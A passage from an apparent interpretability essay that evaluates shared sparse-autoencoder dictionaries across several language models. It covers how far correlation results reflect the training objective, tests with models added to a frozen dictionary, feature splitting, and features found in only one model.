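A shared dictionary could look successful because training forces the models to agree. Ognev and colleagues measure three things, and training also rewards two of them: whether models select the same features and whether the features' strengths correlate. Some of the agreement clearly comes from this training. When they removed the penalty for rebuilding one model from another in an earlier version, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the typical overlap among all four models' 50 strongest examples of a feature fell from 20 to 10.

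When the models select features together, a feature is available to all of them or to none, which by itself raises the correlation. The SharedSAE work addresses this mainly by letting each model select features alone. SharedSAE's median correlation then fell only from 0.90 to 0.785, whereas that of SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, fell from 0.94 to 0.

SPARC's four models had some features in common despite its result of zero. For any given token, all four selected 49 of the same 128 features, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. But Gemma used fewer than 8,000 features overall, while OLMo used about 31,000. Most of the features in the comparison fired rarely and showed no agreement.

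Having each model select alone removes the coupling during the test, but the encoders have already learned to agree. Models that join later provide a stronger test because they can't have shaped the dictionary. In four runs, Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three models, froze it and then added the fourth. The added models reached the same median correlation of 0.785 and explained about 98% as much variance as their own SAEs. Hunyuan 1.8B, from a laboratory with no model in the original set, matched its own SAE.

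Even these models' encoders were trained partly on features determined by the original models, so their agreement isn't spontaneous either. It is still informative, because each encoder receives only its own model's activations, and its output can correlate with the others' on new text only if those activations carry the necessary information. The agreement also held up fairly well on Wikipedia, which was not in the dictionary's training data, with a median correlation of 0.72.

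The results therefore support the claim that a simple encoder can read the same concepts from all of these models. They don't show that separately trained SAEs would find the same units, and the matched SAEs suggest that they often wouldn't. The first claim is usually enough for carrying labels between models, but a study of which features a model develops by itself needs the second.

### One level of detail

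A dictionary of fixed size also imposes one way of dividing concepts on every model. SharedSAE still splits some concepts, with two features for the word "United", for example, but both features exist in all four models and fire on the same passages in each. A split that every model shares doesn't disrupt a chain of matches, because each half keeps its own number in every model. By the same reasoning, selecting features jointly should put any gaps from absorption in the same places across models, although the gaps could shift when each model selects features alone.

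The problem returns as soon as there are two references. If another group trains a larger shared dictionary, or the same group retrains its own, someone has to match the old features to the new ones, and splits and combined features cause the same difficulties there. Ognev and colleagues found that three seeds explained almost the same amount of variance, but this doesn't show that they learned the same features. Nested dictionaries could offer several levels of detail within one reference, which would reduce the need for a second.

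### Concepts that only one model has

A concept found in only one model may not get a feature at all, because joint selection works against it. Suppose one feature has a scaled strength of 0.20 in one model and 0 in the other three, while another has 0.06 in all four. Their totals are 0.20 and 0.24, so the second feature is selected ahead of the first, even though it is weaker in the only model where the first appears. The steps that use only one model's strengths reduce this effect, since the first feature would rank ahead of the second whenever its own model was used.

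Ognev and colleagues looked for features that belong to only one model. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features appeared to be specific to one model, but only 305 of these still did on 100,000 tokens. Many of the others were shared, and the rest fell below the threshold for regular use. The researchers then examined the 66 single-model features with the weakest evidence of sharing. For 41 of them, the other models' encoders responded to the same text before any selection. Only 24 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in one model alone, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma.

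This shows that few features in the dictionary are exclusive to one model. The models could still have many exclusive concepts, because a concept that training left out has no feature to count. The 3.4% shortfall in explained variance could include some of these concepts, along with ordinary reconstruction error. A common space can also lose information because it has fewer dimensions than a model. When OLMo 2 7B, with 4,096 dimensions, joined the 3,072-dimensional space of Kim and colleagues, the round trip preserved only 73% of its variance, compared with about 97% or more for the other models.

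One could look for the missing concepts by training a small extra SAE for each model on whatever the shared dictionary fails to reconstruct. These SAEs' features would have no partners in the reference, so a chain that reached one of them would correctly stop.
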